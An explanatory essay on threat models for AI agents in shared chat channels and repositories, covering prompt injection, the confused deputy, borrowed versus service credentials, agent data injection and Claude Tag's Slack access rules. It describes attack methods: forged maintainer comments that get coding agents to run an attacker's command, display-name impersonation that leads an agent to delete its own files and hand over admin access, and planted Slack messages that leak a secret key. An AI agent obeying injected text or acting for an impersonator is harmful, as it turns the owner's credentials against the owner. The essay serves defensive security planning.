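# Threat models for AI agents that outsiders can reach through shared or public channels

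## What a reachable agent is and how text can misdirect it

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running code, querying a database, opening a pull request or sending a message. The agent's owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. Many owners now place agents in workplace chat channels, public code repositories and support inboxes, where people the owner never chose can start the agent or give it text to read. A threat model for the agent sets out who might misuse it, by what route, and what they could reach or destroy. A misused agent can do more harm than a chatbot that only returns text, because the agent carries credentials, the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that it may read or change something.

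### One run, from trigger to output

A run begins with a trigger, such as a mention in a chat, a new issue in a repository, an incoming email or a scheduled time. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes a run in Claude Tag, a product in public beta that puts the company's model Claude into the workplace chat service Slack. A user, Jordan, mentions Claude in a channel of 19 members and asks what is still open before a product launch. The mention starts a session in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that serves only that thread. Claude reads 14 open threads, checks them against a launch plan in Drive and drafts a summary. Four minutes in, a colleague, Sam, replies in the thread and asks for some vendor quotes as well. Although he does not mention Claude, the session adds his request to the work. The summary then appears in the thread, where the whole channel can read it.

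The agent retrieved the launch plan with a credential that neither Jordan nor Sam supplied. Anthropic keeps such credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent requests something from a data warehouse, for example, the request goes through a proxy, which checks the destination against an administrator's rules and only then attaches the matching credential. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the credential, so an attacker can't get it by persuading the agent to reveal it. This doesn't stop an attacker from persuading the agent to use the credential, because the proxy still receives a permitted request to a permitted host.

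An outsider can take part in a run like this as an invoker, an author, or a reader. The invoker is the person or program that triggers the run, here Jordan. An author is anyone whose text the agent reads during the run, whether or not they started it. That includes Sam and everyone who posted in those 14 threads or can edit the launch plan, most of whom will never know that the run took place. A reader is anyone who can see what the agent posts. In Claude Tag, readers are the channel's members, who can also open a full record of the session, including every tool call.

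Authors are usually the largest group and the hardest to list. Claude's workspace search finds messages in public channels it has never joined, and its web search returns pages that anyone may have written. The invoker can also be hard to identify. Anthropic notes that Claude may answer a message that does not mention it, and *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that since August 2026 Claude has used context from across the channel to decide when to do so. Somebody can therefore become an invoker by writing an ordinary remark to a colleague. Schedules and repository events also start runs, with the same access as a typed request.

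### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes the prompt. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the agent reads while working on a task, such as a file, an issue, a web page or an email.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) popularized the term "prompt injection", although Willison later credited a tweet from four months earlier with coining it. His example, from Riley Goodside, was a translation prompt. To build a translation service with such a prompt, a developer joins a fixed instruction and the customer's text into one string and sends it to the model. Goodside put a competing instruction in the text to be translated, and the model followed it. It did so again after he added a warning about this trick to the fixed instruction.

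At that stage people were mostly attacking their own sessions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with no access to an application could steer it by leaving instructions where it was likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where the assistant could read the open page, text invisible to the human visitor still affected the model. The paper compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

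Definitions of prompt injection still differ. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* counts only attacks from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. That definition suits a personal assistant with one user but fits a shared agent badly, because the person invoking a shared agent may be a stranger using it with someone else's credentials. Its owner therefore has to plan for injections from both invokers and third parties. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into output that embarrasses its vendor. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as the vendor's problem.

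A language model cannot simply ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place, because it has no separate channels for instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The owner's instructions, the invoker's request and a stranger's web page are all in that sequence. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database engine never interprets the contents as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he thought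 it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

Developers mark the segments with role tags, such as "user" and "tool output", and train models to treat tool output as information without authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those tags affect the model's internal processing. They placed identical passages inside different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Under the correct tags, the classifiers identified passages from the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags,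 which should have marked those passages as someone else's words, so the style of the text determined the result and the tags hardly mattered.

That example is one conversation with one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, and the degree of confusion predicted which injections would succeed. They argue that a command in a web page works because it sounds like something a user would write.

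They leave some room for improvement, since a model that tracked the source of its text would resist new attacks, whereas present defences seem to rely on recognising familiar ones. Others are gloomier. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The attacks have also become less crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, like the plausible business messages that fool human staff, and that a filter has to detect the lie in such a message, often without the context to do so. An owner deploying an agent today should assume that some injections will work.

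### The confused deputy

What an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on the agent's authority, and this part of the problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write,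 and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to express which one it was relying on when it opened a file. The obvious patches were inadequate, because a list of forbidden file names would need revision whenever someone added a sensitive file, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with legitimate business there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

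Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without rights to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it. The term "confused deputy" now covers any program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

An agent can be in the same position as the compiler when its owner gives it a credential for a private repository. If a channel member with no account on that repository asks for a summary of the code, the agent fetches the code with its own credential, and the repository allows this because it checks only the agent's access. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, a post from June 2026, describes this case and treats it as intended behaviour wherever an administrator has granted the channel that access, calling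 the arrangement unusual but necessary. Whether the agent is a confused deputy depends on whether the owner would have shown that member the code directly, which software cannot observe.

An agent is harder to secure than the compiler was. The compiler took its file name from the customer who ran it, while an agent may take direction from anyone whose text it reads during a run. Hardy's colleagues could also rewrite the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, but a model that blends all its input cannot reliably track whose request an action carries out. For this reason, David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants owners to constrain its actions with ordinary, deterministic software.

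Few agents seem to get such constraints by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, audits the public code of three agent toolkits. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none checks whether the particular values in a call are authorised unless the developer adds that check. A payment tool may then accept any well-formed destination account that the model supplies, much as Tymshare's operating system accepted any file name in SYSX.

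### Borrowed credentials and service identity

An agent with borrowed credentials runs as the user who invoked it. It can open what that user can open, and its actions appear in the logs under that user's name. An agent with a service identity has its own accounts and credentials, with rights that an administrator sets in advance. Glean's *Agent identity* describes both arrangements for its workplace agents. These agents borrow the user's credentials by default, while an agent that uses service credentials has the same permissions no matter who invokes it.

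An agent that borrows its invoker's permissions has the advantage that the invoker cannot use it to reach anything closed to them. But it exposes the invoker to anyone who writes text the agent reads. A sentence in a shared document may steer the agent, which has all of the invoker's permissions. Glean points out that when the invoker is an executive, those permissions can go far beyond what the task requires. Hardy mentioned this related problem in passing, noting that users give their authority to any program they run and that Trojan horses exploit this.

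Having an agent borrow a user's credentials causes problems in a shared channel. Anthropic gives the example of three engineers and a product manager debugging with one agent, and asks whose permissions should apply. No single person is the right choice throughout. Agents also do scheduled work and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off. A borrowed token can expire in the meantime, and Glean warns that the run then fails silently. Using an agent that holds nobody's personal credentials also protects privacy, because the channel cannot become a way into somebody's private files.

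Designers give the agent its own accounts and attach its rights to a scope, which is a place such as a channel, workspace or repository. As a result, the agent's reach "never changes based on who asked", as Anthropic puts it, so the newest contractor in a channel gets as much from the agent as the head of engineering. Connected systems that used to check each individual's rights now check only the agent's.

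Products mix the two arrangements. Claude Tag uses service accounts in channels and the user's own account in one-to-one messages. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* compares it with a sister product, Claude Code in Slack, which runs on the requester's account even when the request comes from a channel. A newer option lets Claude Tag use one person's connectors, the links to their outside tools, for that person's task in a channel, once they agree. Requests from other people in the thread still run on the channel's access, and Anthropic designed Claude to treat those people's posts during the task as information, not instructions. To the extent that the model itself has to maintain this distinction, it depends on the separation that Ye and colleagues found to be weak.

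### The lethal trifecta and the limit it suggests

The simplest test of an agent's exposure is whether it has what Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can write the content can get the agent to send out the data. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

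The ways an agent can send out stolen data are easy to overlook. The data can leave in a web request, through an image that loads from an outside address, or through a link that a user clicks. An agent that posts in public can leak it in an ordinary reply, since the attacker can read the reply too. Some jobs make one of the conditions unavoidable. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of reviewing a stranger's pull request (a proposed change to the code), which requires the agent to read untrusted content. The owner then has to remove a different condition, either by keeping secrets out of the agent's reach or by turning off its network access.

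The test covers only theft. Tymshare's compiler would have passed it because no private data leaked, even though the billing records were lost. An agent that can delete files or issue refunds can do comparable damage without any way to send data out. OpenAI's broader terms, "source" and "sink", cover such cases. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

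Owners of reachable agents can seldom block outside text, because handling it is the agent's job. The remaining option is to limit the agent's privileges. David C relays a principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

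A run should hold no right that its least trusted party should not have. The least trusted party is the person to whom the owner would directly grant the fewest rights, counting both the people who invoke the agent and anyone who wrote text it reads. Anthropic offers administrators a narrower version, in which they can fit a channel's access to its "least-privileged member". This covers everyone in the channel but not the author of a web page the agent reads. Anthropic's post also reports that the teams that get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start, so a strict limit makes the agent less useful.

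## Deciding which people and programs to treat as attackers

To limit a run to the rights of its least trusted party, an owner needs to list every person and program that could take part in it and decide how much to trust each one. Most owners can name the people they deployed the agent for. They are more likely to miss the guests those people invite, the outsiders whose text reaches the agent through a document or a form, and other programs.

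### Listing the parties

The list of potential attackers should cover everyone who can start a run, write text the agent reads, change its stored memory, instructions or schedules, or read its output. The same person can often do several of these things.

The owner can work out who might invoke the agent by checking each trigger. A mention or an email has an obvious sender. A scheduled run comes from whoever created the schedule, and a repository event may come from a stranger who opened an issue. Programs can trigger an agent too. Claude Tag has an optional rule that limits its use to people in the organisation, but Anthropic notes that the rule covers only messages people send themselves, and that Claude can still reply to an app, bot or workflow whose post mentions it. If such a workflow posts the answers from a web form, anyone who can fill in the form can start a run.

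Authors are harder to trace than senders, because the sender of a message may not have written its text. For example, an employee may paste a customer's complaint into a channel. Webhooks, the automatic messages that one system sends another when something happens, raise the same problem. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, memory and tools on the owner's machine. Its documentation page *Prompt injection* advises owners to distrust a webhook's contents even when they control the sending system, because the webhook may carry mail or web text from outside. Restricting who can start the agent does not keep out text written by others. Even with a list of approved senders, OpenClaw by default still includes quoted replies and thread history from everyone else in the model's input.

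Stored text can affect runs long after its author has left. According to Anthropic, Claude saves what it learns in public channels to a memory shared across the workspace, and anyone in a channel can correct or remove entries. Someone could therefore influence a run in a channel they have never joined.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, traced this route through three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while disclosure to the maintainers continues. They looked for cases where an agent saves text that an attacker influenced, a later run loads that text into the model's input, and the model then takes a risky action. They found 31 files or other stores that could carry such text from one run to the next. The frameworks load text from 26 of these into the user's part of the prompt, where the models complied with it more often than with text in the system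 prompt. The preprint describes compliance only as high or lower, without figures.

Scheduled check-ins make this worse because they start automatically. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw by default starts a run every 30 minutes and tells the model to follow a checklist file. Anyone who gets a line into that file can influence every later check-in.

Readers see whatever other people get the agent to post, and some readers may never have joined the channel. OpenClaw's agents run on a gateway, the server process that connects them to their channels and tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, any agent running outside a sandbox can by default read the sessions of every other agent on its gateway, including other users' transcripts.

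### Four questions about each party

One test is whether somebody answerable to the owner decided to let each particular person in. Public repositories have no such vetting, since anyone with a free account can comment. A company's chat can be nearly as open internally. In most Slack workspaces, any member can join a public channel. Anthropic warns that if an administrator attaches credentials to such a channel, its join policy becomes "the effective access control".

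Whether to treat a person or program as an attacker depends partly on whether ordinary software, such as the chat platform or the program that passes messages to the agent, checks who they are instead of leaving that to the model.

An agent can become a confused deputy for a person or program that gains rights through it that they do not hold themselves. If they gain no new rights, the agent only saves them time. The answer depends on the particular right. An engineer may already have full access to the source code but none to payroll, so an agent with access to both can be harmless in her hands when it works on the code and dangerous when it works on payroll.

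A person can be held to account for an action only if a record connects it to them and they would face some consequence, such as dismissal or a claim for breach of contract. Someone using a throwaway account meets neither condition.

The third answer shows what a party could take, and the other three give some idea of how likely it is to try. If a party can join unvetted, if nothing but the model checks its identity, or if nobody could hold it to account, the owner should treat it as an attacker for every right it would gain. The table gives typical answers for an agent that has its own service identity and works in a company chat or a public repository.

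| Party | Can they join without vetting? | Does the platform check who they are? | Would they gain rights? | Could anyone hold them to account? | How to treat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Yes | No, or only that they have an account | Yes | Rarely | As an attacker |
| First-time contributor | Yes | The account, not the person | Yes | Rarely | As an attacker until a maintainer has vetted them |
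| Customer in a shared channel | Partly, because the customer's firm picks its own staff | Yes | Yes | Through the contract with their firm | As an attacker for anything beyond that customer's own data |
| Guest or contractor | No, somebody invited them | Yes | Usually | Through their contract | As an attacker for anything beyond their project |
| Employee without the relevant access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | As an outsider to that data and a colleague otherwise |
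| Employee with the relevant access | No | Yes | No | Yes | As trusted for that access |
| Compromised employee account | Yes, a stolen login is enough | The check passes for the wrong person | Yes | No, the record names the victim | As an attacker with an employee's reach |
| Another bot | Depends on who may install bots | The bot, but not the authors of what it posts | Often | Only through its owner | As the least trusted author whose text it passes on |

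The four answers for a first-time contributor are nearly the same as those for a stranger. A friendly tone or a useful first patch may make people more willing to help, but it does not change any of the answers.

The bot needs its own rule because it can pass on an attack even when no attacker controls it. For example, a monitoring bot that posts error messages from a public website may post text that a visitor typed into the site. Mellafe Zuvic lists handoffs between agents among the places where an attacker's content can enter. The two agents may also have different rights. In Zha and Wang's tests, some agents could run any code and others could only work with files and messages, but they shared channels and treated each other's messages as normal working context. OpenClaw lets any two agents message each other by default, until the owner sets a list of permitted agents or turns the feature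 off.

### Why the platform has to check identity

A model that has to work out who is speaking can only go by what it reads. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks with email accounts, command-line access and a presence on Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. In one case, a participant changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel with the agent. According to the summary in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people authorise agents' actions, the agent inferred from the name and tone that this was the owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

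Caution did not help when the agents sought confirmation from the wrong source. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it. Two others rightly distrusted a manipulative email, but then tried to verify their owner by asking the user of a Discord account to confirm their own identity, even though the account might have been compromised.

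These are single demonstrations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The agents also had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions, so a more limited agent would have lost less.

A chat platform can identify who sent a message more reliably than the model can. When people log in, the platform ties their messages to a permanent account identifier that, unlike a display name, they cannot edit. Software in front of the model can compare that identifier with a list of permitted accounts and drop messages from anyone else. The model receives a name only as text, which anyone could have typed. OpenClaw has an option to match people by name on Discord, Slack, Microsoft Teams and several other services, but the setting's name includes the word "dangerously", and the product's security audit flags it. The mail system needs to make similar checks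 on the sender's name in an email.

OpenClaw advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume throughout that the model can be manipulated. It says most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", rather than exotic exploits.

### Agent data injection

Even if the platform verifies an author's name and passes it to the model, an attacker may still change which name the model reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, posted July 2026) demonstrates this. In agent data injection, the model mistakes a stranger's text for a fact that the system supplied, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the result of a check it has already run. The agent then continues its user's task with false information. This differs from the more familiar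 kind of injection, in which the model mistakes data for an instruction.

The paper distinguishes instruction injection from data injection. In both, the attacker can add text only to the untrusted part of the agent's data. An instruction injection succeeds if the model responds almost as though that text were part of its instructions, and a data injection succeeds if the model responds almost as though the text were part of the trusted data.

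This works because language models infer the structure of the records they read. An agent that retrieves comments usually receives them with punctuation separating each author's name from the comment itself. A conventional parser applies exact rules, so it treats everything inside a comment as part of that comment. A language model can mistake text that merely resembles the start of a new record for a second comment, written by whichever author the attacker chose. Even poor imitations worked, including ones with punctuation that a parser would have rejected.

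Choi and colleagues first tried this on real products. In the test most like a shared repository, a developer asked a coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix from a GitHub issue. The attacker could only post comments on the issue, but made one look like it came from a maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable, and the attacker's command ran on the developer's machine. All three agents ask the user before running a command, but the request included reasoning that repeated the false attribution. The researchers therefore expect users to approve it, though they don't report testing this with users. In another test, a forged record of a code check led the same three agents to merge a malicious pull request without reviewing the code.

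Browsing agents had a related weakness. A planted product review could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click the wrong button and possibly buy something. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

The researchers then measured six models on 157 test cases, with tasks such as naming the author of the first comment or counting the events in a calendar. An attack counted as successful if the model returned the attacker's data. On records in JSON, a common data format, the success rate ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between. On web pages, it ranged from 33.3% for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for both OpenAI models. Even without an attack, the models got 15% to 19%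 of the JSON questions wrong.

In a further experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.2 did simulated office tasks. Data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts, while conventional instruction injection succeeded in only 0.2% of 935. The 0.2% figure probably overstates the model's safety, because those attacks came from an existing benchmark. OpenClaw's guidance cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt. Still, the comparison shows that training a model to ignore planted instructions does little to stop attackers from corrupting the facts it relies on.

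Most of the added defences still let attacks through. A filter for injected instructions missed all 108 data injections. Adding random labels to the field names, which an attacker would have to guess, cut the attack success rate to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary work. Strictly tracking where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence.

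The attacker in these tests knew the format in which the agent receives its data. That format is easy to learn for open-source tools and harder to learn for cloud services. The models date from 2025, so the rates may differ for newer models. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack as valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. The outlet knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

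An owner therefore cannot rely on telling the model to follow only the maintainers. Ordinary software has to check who wrote each comment in the original record, where the author's name is still separate from the text, and withhold comments from anyone who is not a maintainer before the model sees them.

### What published threat models assume

OpenClaw's documentation assumes that everyone using an agent trusts each other. In May 2026 it described a personal assistant with one trusted operator per gateway. It now also supports a "mutually trusting team", but people who do not trust each other still need separate gateways, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority. The project therefore closes reports that assume hostile users on one gateway, as well as reports of prompt injection that does not bypass a policy, login or sandbox.

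The limit is clear, but the owner has to notice when a deployment crosses it. Adding the agent to a group chat with one untrusted outsider is enough to cross it. Shapira and colleagues did much the same by putting owners and attackers on the same Discord servers, so their results apply to a use that OpenClaw does not support. Zha and Wang argue that people use these agents in group channels anyway, which makes the results relevant to actual deployments.

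GitHub uses write access to the repository to decide whom to trust. Only people with that access can start its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and opens pull requests, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else. This rule does well on the four questions because someone has already decided whom to trust with the code, the platform enforces that decision, and a person who can change the code gains little from an agent that does it for them.

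GitHub guards less completely against people who write the text its agent reads. It acknowledges that people can hide messages in issues assigned to the agent, and it strips out hidden text such as HTML comments. An outsider's visible text still reaches the agent when a maintainer assigns it the issue. Automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, ignore events from people without write access unless the owner opts in. If the owner does, strangers' text can become part of the prompt.

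Claude Tag's default boundary between trusted users and outsiders is roughly membership of the company's Slack workspace. Anyone in a channel where an administrator or colleague has added Claude can address it, but Claude is off in channels that include guests or another company until someone changes the setting. This keeps most outsiders from starting a run, but it gives all members the channel's access, whatever their own rights. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it planned an optional layer under which Claude would act only if both the channel's profile and the requester's own permissions allowed it. This would stop people from gaining rights by invoking the agent, but it would not address attackers who write a document that the agent reads on an authorised person's behalf.

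Academic papers usually assume an attacker who can only place text where an agent will find it. Mellafe Zuvic's adversary "controls content, not code", and Zha and Wang and Choi and colleagues assume similar attackers. The assumption is useful because an attack that works for such a limited attacker will also work for a stronger one. But Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the user's prompt, which can be false in a shared channel, where the attacker may be the user.

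*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes three kinds of attacker: one who plants external content, one who distributes malicious plugins, and a "malicious tenant", an authorised user who tries to break out of an isolated session to reach other people's data. This list still omits the colleague who, without breaking out of a session, asks for a file that the shared agent can open. The paper also excludes social engineering outside the agent's own channels, so its model doesn't cover an employee who gives a password to a convincing caller.

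The owner of a shared agent can apply the attacker model from academic papers to people who write content the agent reads, and OpenClaw's warning about shared authority to people who invoke the agent. Neither covers how suspicious the owner should be of an ordinary colleague.

### Colleagues and stolen accounts

There are good reasons not to treat colleagues as attackers. The company vetted them, the platform identifies them, and they could lose their jobs. OpenClaw's guidance lets teammates who already trust each other share authority over an agent if it does only business work, on its own machine and with its own accounts. Treating colleagues as attackers also makes an agent less useful. Anthropic found in its own offices that each system connected to Claude makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine a discussion, a document, a ticket and a database query in one answer. An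 agent restricted to what the least trusted employee may see can do little of this. And employees can misuse data they already have access to without an agent's help.

That last argument does not cover employees who lack the access. A firm that keeps payroll records from its engineers has decided that they do not need the records, which does not mean it suspects them. Putting an agent with payroll access in the engineering channel makes the records available to them anyway, without anyone having reconsidered that decision. A curious question or a careless request can then expose the data, even if nobody is hostile. Colleagues can also unknowingly pass on an outsider's instructions by forwarding an email or sharing a document.

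Companies already restrict trusted staff in other ways. GitHub does not let the person who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it, so someone else must still check the change, as is usual. It also names that person as co-author of the agent's commits. Without such a link, an employee might use the agent to do things they would not do under their own name, because the connected system's log would list only the agent's account.

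A stolen account is a stronger reason for caution. The platform's identity check confirms only the account, so a thief using it passes. The thief can then use everything the channel's agent can reach without knowing which systems the company uses. Claude Tag, for example, will list what it can access for anyone in the channel who asks. Some of the usual obstacles may also be missing. Anthropic states that an organisation's list of approved network addresses does not apply to messages people send Claude in Slack. The logs will still help to reconstruct what happened, but the thief's actions will appear under the account owner's name.

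None of these works measures how often employees misuse shared agents or how often thieves reach an agent through a stolen account, so an owner has to decide on each right separately, by the size of the possible loss. An owner might let any account in the channel read the product roadmap, but should not let any single account delete a customer database, however senior its holder. Rights as dangerous as deletion should be kept out of the shared agent or require approval from a second person, whom the agent's software contacts by a route the requester does not control.

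## Threats in shared chat channels

A shared chat channel can include colleagues, guests, customers and bots at once, and its membership may change while an agent is working. To model the threats, the agent's owner needs to find out who can join the channel, who can start the agent, whose messages it reads without being prompted, and who sees its replies. The answers depend on both the chat platform's settings and the agent's, and different administrators may control each.

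Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in Slack on 23 June 2026, is a good case study because its documentation covers all of these questions and two security firms examined the product within weeks. Anthropic has since changed several of the rules, so its December 2026 documentation differs in places from what the firms saw in July.

### How a channel gets its access

Administrators give Claude Tag access through access bundles, which can hold credentials for outside services, a list of code repositories and a list of permitted websites. An administrator can attach a bundle to the whole organisation, one Slack workspace or a single channel. Pluto Security, a firm that sells security tools for workplace AI, explains how these levels combine. A channel inherits the bundles attached to its workspace and organisation, and Claude can use any repository they grant. If several bundles hold a credential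 for the same service, Claude uses the one attached closest to the channel. A channel whose own bundle lists only one repository may therefore still have access to every repository in the organisation's bundle.

Everyone in the channel can use this access through Claude, including anyone who joins later. Somebody has to let newcomers into a private channel, but Anthropic warns that in a public channel, who gets the access depends on the join policy. Suppose an administrator connects a sales database to a public channel so that the sales team can query it. An employee from another department could join and ask Claude for the figures, even though the database would have refused that employee's own login. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) quotes the warning and Anthropic's advice to keep more powerful credentials in private channels.

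Tenable, a security company that works with Anthropic, says that for services such as Google Drive, the bundle reuses the login of the administrator who connected them. If that is the administrator's everyday account, other people in the channel may be able to access documents they shouldn't see. According to Pluto Security, Anthropic recommends connecting a dedicated account for each service.

Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June through HackerOne, a service for reporting security problems. Anthropic replied the same day, explaining the access model, and on 2 July confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process and documentation to the product team. In its published review, Tenable treats the design as something to configure carefully, not as a vulnerability. It argues that inviting someone to a channel gives them no new permissions, because the bundle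 fixes what Claude can reach. That is true of the newcomer's own accounts, but the newcomer can now direct an agent that has permissions they lack. Tenable takes this into account by advising owners to require approval for invitations to sensitive channels and to review each channel's members and bundles together.

Once Claude Tag is installed, any workspace member can add it to a channel, though installation alone doesn't add it to any. Members can invite it by command or press a button when Claude suggests a channel. Anthropic notes that when a member uses the button, Slack's audit log records that the Claude app joined but not who invited it. A Slack administrator may therefore be unable to tell who added it.

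Owners can keep Claude out of sensitive channels by blocking certain names, such as any containing "confidential", or by turning Claude off everywhere and then on only in chosen channels. The second method is safer because a name rule misses any sensitive channel whose name does not match it. Anthropic also warns that name rules do not always work in large Slack installations with several workspaces.

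### Who can start Claude and whose messages it reads

By default, anyone in a channel with Claude can start it by mentioning it. An owner can restrict this to people who have a Claude account in the organisation and, on the Enterprise plan, a suitable role. Every built-in role qualifies, so the role requirement excludes only people whose custom roles withhold access. The restriction applies to the whole workspace, and Anthropic offers no way to list permitted people for a single channel. An owner who wants only the finance team to use Claude in the finance channel therefore has to control who joins that channel.

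The restriction prevents excluded people from starting runs, but their text can still reach Claude. If an excluded employee replies in a thread that a permitted colleague started, Claude receives the reply with a label marking its sender as someone who cannot use Claude. Claude can read the reply for context but is not supposed to act on it. Excluded people can also read Claude's answers in any channel they belong to.

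Claude can answer posts by apps, bots and workflows. In July, however, Pluto Security reported that Claude ignored posts that Slack had labelled as coming from a program, and counted this as protection against anyone operating Claude through Slack's API. An owner who still relies on that finding could leave a workflow open to outsiders.

By default, Claude's workspace search also brings in text from public channels that Claude has not joined. An owner can limit the search to channels Claude is in, but cannot turn it off. Any member who can post in a public channel may therefore write text that reaches a Claude run elsewhere in the workspace.

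In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that someone with an account in a Slack workspace could plant instructions in a public channel, and that Slack's own assistant, Slack AI, might retrieve them while answering a colleague's question. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the colleague asked about a secret key stored in a private channel that the attacker had no access to. Slack AI's answer included a link that would send the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it. Slack at first replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It later released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

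Claude Tag's search excludes private channels, so a run in a public channel cannot find a secret in a private one. A run inside a private channel can still combine private and public content, because Claude can read that channel and search public ones during the same task. To steal the private data, an attacker would also need a way to get it out, and controls on Claude's network access make that harder.

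Anyone who joins a channel later can read Claude's earlier answers because, as Tenable points out, new members can scroll back through its history. Claude's session transcripts contain the messages it saw, earlier versions of edited messages and data it retrieved from connected tools. According to Anthropic, deleting or editing a message in Slack does not change a transcript that already includes it. An employee who pastes a password into a thread and then deletes the message should still change the password.

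### Guests and people from other companies

Slack distinguishes guests, who have limited accounts in the company's own workspace, from people at another company who join through a shared channel, which Slack calls a Slack Connect channel. One Claude Tag setting governs both groups. The table lists the setting's three values as Anthropic documented them in December 2026.

| Setting | In a channel with a guest | In a channel shared with another company |
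|---|---|---|
| Restrict (the default) | Claude posts a notice and does not do the work | Claude does not answer and posts no notice |
| Channel only | Claude answers, using only access attached directly to that channel | The same limited access |
| Full access | Claude keeps the channel's usual access but cannot search the workspace or read other channels | The same limited access as Channel only |

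Only an owner of the Claude organisation can choose Full access. Other administrators can switch between Restrict and Channel only. The cap in the last column prevents another company's staff from using the access that Claude inherits from the workspace, unless an administrator has attached a bundle specifically for channels shared with other companies.

Under the Channel only setting, Claude does not get the credentials, repositories and instructions that the channel would otherwise inherit. Guests can start Claude by mentioning it or replying in a thread it has joined, but they cannot approve permission requests. If a guest joins during a conversation, Claude restarts the conversation with the reduced access when a member next writes in it. If a channel becomes shared with another company, its earlier threads cannot continue. These rules keep material that Claude gathered with full access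 out of later answers to outsiders.

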